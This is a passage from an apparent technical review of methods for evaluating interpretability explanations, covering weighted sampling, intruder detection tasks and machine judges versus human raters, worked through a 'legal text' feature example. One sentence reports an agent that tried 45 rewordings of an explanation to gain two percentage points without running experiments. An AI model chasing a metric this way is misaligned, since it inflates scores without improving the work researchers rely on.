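Uniform sampling also wastes effort when relevant documents are rare. In *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation*, Aslam and Pavlu explain weighted sampling with an election poll. If a candidate's support is mostly rural, a pollster can estimate the vote total more accurately by interviewing more people in the countryside and giving each rural answer less weight. Relevant documents tend to be near the top of a ranking, so an assessor can similarly sample more heavily there. Suppose 250 of a system's top 1,000 results are relevant, and an assessor reads 500 of them. With uniform sampling, the 95% confidence interval for precision is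 0.25 ± 0.038. If the assessor samples the top half three times as heavily as the bottom half, and all the relevant documents are in the top half, the interval shrinks to ± 0.028. If they are all in the bottom half, the estimate is still right on average, but the interval widens to about ± 0.058.

Their method, statAP, applies this to average precision. It records an inclusion probability πₖ for every sampled document and estimates an average as

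Σ (vₖ / πₖ) / Σ (1 / πₖ)

where vₖ is the value of interest for document k. The denominator estimates how many documents there are to average over, which is useful when nobody knows the number of relevant ones. With less than 2% of the pool judged, statAP ranked systems with a τ of 0.85 against the full judgments. Documents that someone has judged for another reason can join the sample with an inclusion probability of 1. An interpretability researcher could use this to judge all of a feature's top activations and sample from everything else, without having to choose between the two approaches.

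In *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to any score that is a weighted sum over individual documents. They tested it on TREC-8 systems with a budget of 250 judgments, or five for each of 50 topics. For one system with a true score of 6.96, reading the top five results for every topic gave 1.93, because unread results counted as irrelevant. Weighted sampling gave 6.86 on average over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Reading all 100 results for two or three randomly chosen topics also gave roughly the right score on average, but its standard deviation of 5.05 was too high for the method to be useful. The 95% confidence intervals computed from the samples contained the true score in 92% to 96% of trials.

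Schnabel and colleagues also show that the best sample depends on the purpose. To find out which of two systems is better, assessors should mostly read documents that the systems rank differently, since a document in the same position in both rankings can't affect the difference between their scores. This cut the variance on the TREC data from 6.60 to 1.45 compared with sampling for both systems at once, so less than a quarter of the judgments would give the same accuracy. By analogy, raters comparing "legal text" with "legal text about contracts" should mostly read passages that the two explanations would probably label differently, such as court rulings.

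A judgment can also be reused if its selection probability is stored with it. Whether a passage is legal text doesn't depend on the feature, so judgments collected for one feature could be used for every other feature with the same explanation. Schnabel and colleagues recommend giving every item a small extra chance of selection to make judgments easier to reuse. A larger extra chance makes the judgments more useful for later systems but less efficient for the current one.

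### Estimating the missed legal passages

Suppose raters have read the 1,000 active passages and found 900 legal ones, and now have 200 judgments to spend on the 99,000 inactive passages. If they spread them evenly, each judged passage stands for 495. About eight will be legal, and the estimated number of missed matches (truly 4,100) has a standard error of

99,000 × √(0.0414 × 0.9586 / 200) ≈ 1,395

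where 0.0414 is the share of inactive passages that are legal. An error of that size in either direction moves the activation rate among matching inputs from 0.18 to 0.14 or 0.25.

A simple classifier can improve on this even if its labels are unreliable. Suppose a keyword search flags 10,000 of the inactive passages, and 4,000 of these are legal. Raters judge 150 flagged passages and 50 unflagged ones.

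| Group | Passages | Legal | Judged | Each judgment stands for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 67 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 89,000 | 100 | 50 | 1,780 | 422 |
| Total | 99,000 | 4,100 | 200 | | 581 |

The total error is √(400² + 422²) ≈ 581, and the activation rate is now uncertain by about 0.02 either way. Sampling inputs evenly would require about 1,150 judgments to be as precise.

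More than half of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, which holds only 100 legal passages. If one of the 50 sampled unflagged passages is legal, it adds 1,780 to the estimated number of legal passages and lowers the estimated activation rate to roughly 0.13. This happens in about one sample in 18. In the other 17, the raters find no legal passages in the unflagged group, so that group adds nothing to the standard error calculated from the sample, which would be about 400.

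So the usual error bar is too small in most samples. If raters find no legal passages among 50 unflagged ones, the rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, or about 5,200 of the 89,000 unflagged passages. To bring that limit below 900, raters would have to read 300 unflagged passages without finding a legal one. A researcher who reports only an estimate of 4,000 ± 400 has in effect assumed that the keyword search found nearly all the legal passages.

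Using a poor classifier to choose the sample can make the estimate less precise than sampling evenly. If the 10,000 flagged passages held only 1,000 of the 4,100 legal ones, the same split of 150 and 50 would have a standard error of about 2,320, compared with 1,395 for even sampling. The estimate would still be unbiased, but that doesn't much help someone who can draw only one sample.

### Choosing images for a correlation

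*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied weighted sampling to explanations of neurons in image classifiers. It used the sample to estimate the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activations and the labels for its explanation. Labelling all 50,000 images in the probing dataset for a single neuron and explanation would have cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could have cost around $1 million.

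The correlation is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. If āᵢ and c̄ᵢ are the activation and label for input i, each standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the correlation is the mean of āᵢ · c̄ᵢ over the dataset. A researcher can draw inputs with unequal probabilities q(x) instead of the uniform probability p(x) = 1/N, where N is the number of inputs, and multiply each sampled product by p(x)/q(x). The average stays the same in expectation for any q that gives every relevant input a chance of being drawn. This is importance sampling, a form of inverse-probability weighting in which the researcher picks q to make the estimate as precise as possible.

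The estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to |ā · c̄|, the size of the input's contribution. If h is an input's contribution, the variance of one weighted draw is the mean of (h·p/q)² minus the square of the true correlation. Only the first term depends on q. It can't be smaller than the square of the mean size of h·p/q, and that mean size is Σ|h|·p for any q. The variance is therefore lowest when every weighted draw has exactly that size, which happens when q is proportional to |h|.

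For the legal example, with yes/no activations, the ideal distribution would be as follows.

| Passages | Number | Contribution of each (ā · c̄) | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and legal | 900 | 43.4 | 90.3% |
| Active, other text | 100 | −2.3 | 0.5% |
| Inactive and legal | 4,100 | −0.44 | 4.2% |
| Inactive, other text | 94,900 | 0.02 | 5.1% |

After weighting, every draw counts as either +0.43 or −0.43. About 95% are positive, so the average is 0.39, the correlation calculated earlier. With 180 weighted draws, the standard error would be about 0.014. With 180 uniform draws, it would be about 0.31, nearly as large as the correlation, because the result would depend on whether the sample included one, two or three of the 900 passages that matter most.

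Nobody can use the ideal distribution, since it depends on the labels that the raters are supposed to provide. *Beyond Top Activations* replaces them with guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. SigLIP can score the whole dataset in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Its guesses only guide the choice of images at this stage, so mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The final distribution is

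q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

so a fifth of the draws are uniform. That fifth protects against images that SigLIP wrongly considers unimportant. No image's chance of selection can fall below a fifth of what it would be under uniform sampling, so no judgment can count for more than five times its uniform weight. (The unflagged passages in the legal example counted for 3.6 times theirs.) In simulations, including the uniform share reduced the error by around 10%, and the exact size of the share made little difference.

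An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), explains how to apply the weights. The researchers first estimate the mean of the labels, weighting each sampled label by p(x)/q(x). They use that mean and the same weights to estimate the standard deviation. Finally, they average the weighted products of the standardised activations and labels. Without the weights in the first two steps, the concept would look far more common than it is, because many images were sampled precisely because they probably show it.

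The proof that q is ideal assumes that the mean and standard deviation of the labels are known, but in practice both have to be estimated from the raters' sample. In the legal example, they depend mostly on the 4,100 missed passages, which get only 4% of the draws from q. Even if the cheap model were perfect, a sample of 180 with a 20% uniform share would contain only seven or eight of these passages. The standard error for the number of missed matches would be about 1,470, slightly larger than the error from spreading 200 judgments evenly over the inactive passages.

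An error of 1,470 has a fairly small effect on the correlation, moving it from 0.39 to about 0.34 or 0.47. It has a larger effect on the activation rate among matching inputs. To measure how much a feature misses, a researcher should design a sample for that purpose, as in the table with 150 flagged and 50 unflagged passages, rather than reuse one designed for correlation. The estimated correlation is also slightly biased because it divides by an estimated standard deviation, though Schnabel and colleagues describe the bias of such ratios as typically small.

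If no low-compute model can predict the labels, the activations alone can guide the sampling. The researchers tried drawing images in proportion to a power of the standardised activation, again with a 20% uniform share. Squaring the activation worked best. This was less accurate than using SigLIP but far more accurate than uniform sampling, and it needs only the activations already recorded.

### What the crowd study found

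The researchers checked their method in two ways before using it. First, they ran a simulation that treated ImageNet's class labels as correct and flipped 23% of them at random to imitate careless raters. Then they hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to judge 600 images for each of 10 neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, with nine raters per image. Because the explanations were ImageNet categories, the researchers could compare the estimated correlations with those computed from the dataset's labels.

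Uniform sampling needed roughly 13 to 15 times as many images as guided sampling to reach the same accuracy. Guided sampling and a Bayesian method for combining ratings together cut the number of judgments in the simulation about fortyfold compared with uniform sampling and majority voting. The combination also did better in the Mechanical Turk test, but that test covered only ten neurons, and the researchers had picked categories that seemed unambiguous. Explanations such as "things with a festive mood" would be harder for both SigLIP and the raters.

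How much guided sampling helps depends heavily on whether SigLIP, the model that guides it, can recognise the concept. The researchers grouped 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They simulated samples of 180 images for each neuron and measured the average error as a fraction of the true correlation.

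| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error with uniform sampling | Error with guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.408 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.513 | 0.210 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.677 | 0.089 |

For the half of the neurons whose concepts were easy to recognise, guided sampling reduced the error more than sevenfold. Where SigLIP's judgments were close to chance, it made almost no difference. It didn't increase the error, probably because it also favours strong activations, which are informative whether or not SigLIP is right. But people's judgments are most valuable for the concepts that a model like SigLIP can't recognise, and for those the method barely reduces the number of judgments needed.

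The main study covered 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Five automatic methods each generated an explanation for every neuron, giving 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. For each pair, 180 images were each judged by three raters, who saw 15 images at a time and selected those that showed the concept. Each batch of 15 cost $0.06 including fees, so the 540 judgments per pair cost $2.16, or $2,160 for the whole study. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000.

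Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on ViT-B/16, or about 0.2 overall. CLIP-Dissect came next with 0.15 overall, and MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on large language models, had about 0.11 and 0.10. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this order partly to what each method is designed to explain. Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, while the methods based on language models use the most strongly activating images and tend to produce explanations that are too specific.

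The exact numbers are uncertain. Based on their validation on Mechanical Turk, the researchers expected the estimated correlation for each pair to be off by an average of 20% to 25% of its true value. Averages over 100 neurons are more precise, but they depend on how the ratings are combined. With a simple majority vote, Linear Explanations still came first, but its average was only 0.12 on both models. The higher-scoring version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP. Without SigLIP, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either model.

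The average correlation was 0.2, but several ViT-B/16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on ibexes and mountain goats. No ResNet-50 neuron scored very highly, and the researchers suspect these neurons respond to too many things for one phrase to cover. One of them activates on both trains and invertebrates. When the researchers let Linear Explanations combine several concepts and scored the results automatically, the average correlation on ResNet-50 rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so some of the low scores are due to the limit of one concept per explanation. The researchers also think methods based on top activations might do better on SAE features, which the study didn't include.

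The ranking of the methods also agreed with a more practical test on three image datasets that ResNet-50 was not trained on. For each class, the researchers picked the neuron whose explanation was most similar to the class name and measured how well that neuron's activations separated the class from the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average AUC was 0.79 with Linear Explanations, 0.76 with CLIP-Dissect and 0.70 with Describe-and-Dissect.

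### Datasets that already have labels

Sampling is unnecessary if every input already has a label, as with the Arabic feature. Bau and colleagues compiled an image dataset with labels for individual pixels, and later methods such as INVERT use the class labels that come with an image collection. With complete labels, both rates and the correlation are exact for that dataset, and testing another thousand features takes almost no extra work.

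*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two such datasets to test SAEs trained on vision models. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of each body part. COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each attribute, the researchers look for the feature with the highest F₁ score, which is the harmonic mean of the match rate and the activation rate. The legal-text feature would have an F₁ of 2 × 0.90 × 0.18 / (0.90 + 0.18) = 0.30.

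Klotz and colleagues also match small groups of features to an attribute, since an SAE may split one concept among several features. Their procedure picks the feature that best fits the labels, removes the images that this feature accounts for, and picks another feature for the remaining images. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves F₁ or, in the main experiments, after three features. The group counts as active when any of its members is active. Suppose a second feature were active on 2,000 of the legal passages that the example feature misses, and on nothing else. Together the two would be active on 3,000 passages, 2,900 of them legal, and F₁ would rise from 0.30 to 0.73. Groups scored higher than single features for all four types of SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested.

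A search through thousands of features will find some that fit almost any label by luck, a problem that doesn't arise when judging one explanation at a time. Klotz and colleagues measured this by running the same search on an SAE with random weights. Its score rose with the number of features, and they subtracted that score from the results for trained SAEs. Trained SAEs did clearly better than random ones on their measure. Some existing measures that don't use concept labels barely differed between trained and random SAEs, and one scored the random SAE higher.

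Even with complete labels, a feature that responds to one part of a bird can match the label for another part if the two usually occur together. The researchers therefore made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply.

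The main limitation is the fixed vocabulary. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and granularity of the annotations limit how good a match can be. If a dataset labels passages only as "legal" or "other", a feature that responds only to contracts gets a low activation rate, and the labels cannot show that a narrower explanation would fit better. The search also looks for features that fit the listed attributes, so a feature that responds to something else may never appear in the results, however clear its meaning is. Free-text explanations can describe anything, so most will have no matching column in any existing dataset.

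Labelled datasets are still useful for testing a sampling plan before paying raters. A researcher can hide the labels, draw 200 inputs, estimate the activation rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the estimate is badly wrong. The simulations in *Beyond Top Activations* tested estimates of correlation with image neurons this way. For text, labels that a formula can assign, such as whether a token is in Arabic script, would allow the same test on features active on one token in ten thousand. A single unexpected match can change the estimate most for these rare features.

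## Judging examples without an explanation

A careful sample can show that "legal text" is a poor explanation of a feature, but not whether a better one exists. The feature may respond to something definite that the explanation missed, or the passages that activate it may have nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose checking which is true before anyone writes an explanation. They count a feature as interpretable if people who have seen some of the passages that activate it can tell activating passages from non-activating ones. People don't have to put the common property into words, and Paulo and Belrose doubt that a short phrase can capture the meaning of every interpretable feature.

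Explanations also add noise. An autointerpretability score depends on the feature, the model that writes the explanation and the model that scores it, so a poor explanation can give a coherent feature a bad score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the scoring procedure on two language models and found that choices about the procedure accounted for most of the variation in scores.

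Researchers have used three main tasks to test examples directly.

| Task | What the rater sees | Chance level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | Five words from a topic and one intruder | 1 in 6 (17%) | Share of raters who pick the intruder |
| Two-image forced choice | Reference images and two new images | 1 in 2 (50%) | Share of correct answers |
| Intruder detection | Four activating texts and one intruder | 1 in 5 (20%) | Share of correct answers, averaged over activation levels |

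### Word intrusion

The oldest of these tasks comes from topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in a collection of documents. A topic model gives every word a probability in each topic, and people usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether those words belong together:

1. Take the five most probable words in a topic.
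2. Add an intruder, which is a word with a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another. Without the second condition, raters might pick the intruder only because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask raters which one doesn't belong.

In a word intrusion task, raters pick the word that doesn't belong. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The usual alternative, according to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), is to have raters grade a topic's quality directly, typically on a three-point scale. Word intrusion has the advantage of a right answer. A rater who can imagine a link between any six words may grade every topic highly, but will still fail to find the intruders.

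A low score usually means that raters found no theme and guessed, but it can also mean that they found a theme that one of the topic's own words didn't fit. One topic from *New York Times* articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words. The topic therefore scored at most 1 in 8, which is below chance, even though its other words had an obvious political theme. Checking which words the raters chose would distinguish this topic from an incoherent one, where their choices would be spread out.

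### Two-image forced choice

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a different task for image classifiers. In the standard version, a rater sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The rater has to choose which of two new images also strongly activates the unit. Raters were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images designed to maximise the activation. Without references, they were close to chance.

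These figures are close to an upper bound, because the researchers took the new images from the extremes of the activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on 767 units from nine networks. Average accuracy with photographs was around 80%. When they used less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply, even with new images from the 99th percentile of activations. Raters' accuracy on a unit in the easy version also poorly predicted their accuracy in the harder ones. So the forced choice has the same weakness as judging only the top activations, unless researchers vary the activation level.

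The task has also provided some of the best evidence from human participants that dictionary methods, the family that includes SAEs, find features that are more coherent than single neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 481 participants in total. For each of 80 neurons per network, they found a corresponding dictionary feature by analysing the images that activated the neuron most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rewrites activations as a combination of learned directions.

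| Experiment | Network | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues noticed that raters could sometimes use a shortcut. If the least-activating reference images show monkeys, and so does one of the new images, a rater can choose the other one without knowing what activates the unit. For Experiments II and III, they therefore selected least-activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. The advantage of dictionary features on ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the shortcut doesn't seem to explain the advantage. But after looking through the trials, they judged that matching had only partly removed the shortcut.

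*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, measured how well raters do by elimination alone. It replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which give almost no information about what activates a unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but raters scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. ViT-B/32's score is about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's is about 23 points above. If elimination also helps more with one kind of feature than another, it could account for part of the difference between neurons and dictionary features.

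### Intruder detection for SAE features

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to SAE features, using short texts because many features are active on several tokens at once. Each trial has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength (deciles) and choose one.
2. Draw four texts from that decile, each 32 tokens long, and highlight the tokens that activate the feature.
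3. Add an intruder, which is a text that activates other features but not this one. Highlight about as many tokens in it, chosen at random.
4. Ask the rater which of the five texts is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, using features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their preprint, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), reported results for 56 features, with 10 to 20 human trials per feature. Average human accuracy was 65%. They also gave the task to five language models and correlated each model's accuracy per feature with the human accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest correlation, at 0.84. The published version has 105 features, an average human accuracy of 64% and a correlation of 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

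In a separate comparison of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 (95% confidence interval about 0.77 to 0.93), and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. The agreement between the two people is encouraging, but each feature had only three to five trials, so one different answer could change its score by 20 to 33 percentage points. People who hadn't designed the task might also agree less, and two raters' scores can correlate even when they chose different texts.

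Human accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weaker ones, though still well above chance. To test whether strong and weak activations have the same meaning, Paulo and Belrose ran a variant in which all five texts activated the feature but one came from a different decile. If a feature has a single meaning that is either present or absent, the rater should only be able to guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features do not have a single meaning that is either present or absent. This is a problem for the argument for judging only top activations, because that argument assumes that weak activations show the same thing as strong ones.

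The effect of leaving out the explanation is less clear. In the published version, the human intruder scores correlated at 0.48 with detection, in which a model reads an explanation and predicts which texts activate the feature. They correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing, which also uses an explanation but asks whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Their correlation with a model's intruder scores was no higher, at 0.75. Highlighting the tokens may therefore matter more than removing the explanation, at least for ranking features.

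### How intruders set the difficulty

In word intrusion, an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. Chang and colleagues think this may be one reason the topic model that was usually best at predicting new text did worst with human raters. That model allows topics to be correlated, so its intruders may often have come from related topics. Intruders can also be very easy to spot. *Word Equations* (2020), a study of word representations, draws them at random from the half of the vocabulary that scores lowest on the property being tested. In one example, raters see "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants", and anyone who notices that four of these words are about insects will find "devote".

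The legal-text feature shows what a test with easy intruders fails to check. The feature is active on 1,000 passages, 900 of them legal, and inactive on another 4,100 legal passages. The 900 might all concern contracts, while only 200 of the 4,100 do, or the 900 might be a haphazard mix of legal texts. Suppose raters recognise what most of the active passages have in common and pick the passage that lacks it, guessing if several passages lack it or none do. Their expected accuracy would be as follows.

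| Source of intruders | The 900 are contracts | The 900 are mixed legal texts |
|---|---|---|
| All inactive passages | 82% | 79% |
| Inactive legal passages only | 79% | 13% |

Most inactive passages are things like recipes or sports reports, so ordinary intruders hardly distinguish the two cases. Legal intruders, which are close negatives used here without an explanation, do distinguish them. If the 900 are contracts, accuracy falls only from 82% to 79%, because about one legal intruder in twenty (200 of 4,100) is itself a contract. If they are mixed legal texts, an inactive legal passage looks just like them. Accuracy then falls below the chance level of 20%, because whenever one of the four active passages isn't legal, raters pick that one, as they did with "taxis".

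Hard intruders, however, test whether the feature separates its passages from similar text. The mixed passages are all legal text, and a rater who sees them next to a recipe will notice that. They fail the harder test because the feature doesn't separate them from other legal text. Researchers who report "intruder accuracy" should also explain how they chose the intruders, because readers otherwise can't tell which test they used.

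### Coherent examples and correct explanations

Success in these tasks shows that the examples share something raters can recognise, but not what it is. If the intruder is a recipe, one rater may be thinking of contracts, another of legal text and a third of formal writing, and all three will pick it out correctly. The intruder's highlighted words are chosen at random, so raters might also succeed by noticing that they look arbitrary.

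People can also be confident about a property and still get it wrong. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants looked at images that activated an SAE feature, described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Of the six vision models tested, participants were most confident on average about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another and matched the images second worst. In a separate task, participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image. The two tasks ranked the models similarly, but the researchers point out that a feature can be easy to locate and hard to describe, or the reverse.

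Success at intruder detection also doesn't show that the feature responds to the property in other passages. With ordinary intruders, the legal feature would score 79% while missing 82% of legal passages. If it missed none, the score would rise only to 82%, because a random inactive passage is rarely legal in either case. Tian and colleagues found that real features have such misses too, and counting them still requires a sample of inactive inputs.

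### Screening features first

Intruder detection is still useful for deciding which features are worth explaining. If raters can find the intruders but an explanation scores badly, the first thing to try is a better explanation. If raters can't find the intruders, rewriting the explanation probably won't help much.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the task this way to a model that predicts protein structure. The study tested 141 features with 24 to 54 trials each, and counted a feature as interpretable if accuracy was at least 50%. A looser criterion, beating the 20% chance level at p < 0.05, would have passed 61 features. But even if none of the 141 were coherent, we would expect about seven to pass a 5% test by chance. With the 50% cut-off, the probability that a feature passes by chance is at most one in a thousand.

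The number of trials matters for the same reason. A rater who guesses has about a 3% chance of getting at least five out of ten trials right, so a rule that passes features at that score could pass about 1,000 incoherent ones in an SAE with 32,000 features. Screening that many features by hand is also expensive, so larger screens rely on machine judges. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their forced-choice task would cost around $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of a single image classifier.

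A feature that fails the screen may still be meaningful. The raters may lack the expertise to recognise the property, or 32 tokens may not provide enough context. It is worth checking whether the raters' wrong answers are scattered or, as with "taxis", concentrated on one unusual example.

For features that pass, the same trials can help test an explanation. *Word Equations* runs word intrusion with and without a label as a hint. If researchers did this for the legal feature, using four contracts and a court ruling as the intruder, the hint "contracts" should help raters find the ruling, while "legal text" should not. The difference in accuracy would measure what the explanation adds to the examples, which an intruder score alone can't measure.

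## Letting models make the judgments

People can't supply enough judgments to screen every feature of a large SAE. Oikarinen and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.004 per judgment. At that rate, 20 judgments for each of 34 million features would cost about $2.7 million, even with only one rater per input. Researchers therefore often use a machine judge, a language or vision model that makes the judgments in place of a person.

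Machine judges have advantages besides price. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, point out that a model applies the same standard throughout, and that anyone with the same model and prompt can add judgments years later under the same conditions. To add human judgments, TREC would have to hire and train assessors again, and Soboroff puts the usual effort at six contractors for two to four weeks per search task. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also consider model judgments typically better than those of ordinary crowdworkers. But they warn that a model can be consistently biased, and asking it again won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time.

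### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The first well-known method of this kind asked a model for numerical predictions instead of yes-or-no answers. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL. They then gave GPT-4 the explanation and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. They called this simulation, because the model has to imitate the neuron, and scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The high-scoring explanations that Huang, Geiger and colleagues later found so inaccurate came from this project.

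Simulation takes a lot of compute and requires details that most explanations don't contain. The explanation "legal text", for example, doesn't specify whether the activation on "plaintiff" should be 4 or 9. Many researchers now use two simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing, which Parkhamchuk and Payne describe in a forum post about Delphi, EleutherAI's library for explaining features. In detection, the model judges whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens do.

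For example, a model might judge the sentence "The tenant shall pay the lessor on Monday" against the feature explanation "legal text". In detection, the model only has to recognise that the sentence comes from a lease. In fuzzing, it should accept a highlight on "lessor" and reject one on "Monday". An explanation that identifies the right topic but not the right words can therefore do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

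A "yes" in detection means the model judges that the explanation applies to the passage, so its answers give the same two rates as human judgments. Researchers often combine the rates into an F₁ score, but the result depends heavily on how many active passages they include. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses 15 active and 85 inactive passages per explanation. For the example feature that is active on 900 legal passages and inactive on another 4,100, a flawless judge would accept about 13.5 of the 15 active passages and 3.5 of the 85 inactive ones, for an F₁ of 0.84. F₁ would be 0.93 with ten passages of each kind, and it is 0.30 over the whole dataset.

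The F₁ score for guessing also depends on the split. A judge that always answers "active" gets 0.26 on the 15/85 split and 0.67 on an even one. Lasy and colleagues describe an earlier method whose inventors reported F₁ above 0.8 for most explanations, using an even split and a lenient prompt. When Lasy and colleagues tested the method more strictly on one of the same kinds of model, its F₁ averaged 0.38.

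An explanation can also score badly because the judge can't apply it. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Delphi's explanations averaged 85% on detection, while those by interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and manipulate the features, averaged 58%. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while a researcher's explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

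Parkhamchuk and Payne think the researchers' explanations were often more accurate. These explanations tried to account for weak activations, and the qualifications this added may have made them harder for the judge to use. That is plausible, but they had no independent human judgments to confirm it. Another possible cause is that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and also scored them, so it may have done better with phrasing like its own. Trying to raise the score can also distort the explanations. In one case, an agent they built that could run experiments on a feature tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points without running any further experiments.

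### Comparisons with human raters

The most direct way to test a machine judge is to have people judge the same inputs. Lasy and colleagues did this for explanations of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. As with SAE features, the rater decides whether an explanation fits the highlighted tokens in a passage. Two people and the model GPT-5.6 Luna each judged 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts. The people agreed with each other on 81% of passages and with the model on 86%.

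Such percentages look high when most of the answers are "no". Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each accept a quarter of the passages at random will agree on 62.5% of them by chance. An agreement of 81% therefore gives a κ of about 0.49, which is what Lasy and colleagues found between their two raters. κ between people and the model was 0.60. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.15, so the model may be somewhat better or worse than a second person. The study covers one layer of one model, and its raters agreed only modestly with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a rather loose standard.

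Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, present an agent that explains what activates an SAE feature, which output tokens the feature promotes, and how the two are related. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated its explanations for 40 features. Their ratings of the explanations of that relationship correlated at 0.81 and 0.78 with the machine judge's. This is encouraging, but the sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, and widely spread cases are easier to rank than similar ones. Liu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the explanations of what activates a feature. They score those by having a model write prompts that should or shouldn't activate the feature, then recording what the feature does.

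In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used small networks built to carry out known programs. Because the researchers knew the role of each component, the judges could compare an agent's description with the correct one.

| What the raters judged | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement of people with models |
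|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an explanation fits a passage | 150 passages | κ = 0.49 | κ = 0.60 |
| Whether an account of a feature's role is plausible | 40 features | correlation 0.87 | correlation 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Whether a description matches a known answer | 68 descriptions | κ = 0.83 | κ = 0.76 |

Only the first row concerns judgments of individual inputs, so high agreement on the other two tasks is weak evidence that a model can decide whether "legal text" fits a particular passage.

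### The dispute in search evaluation

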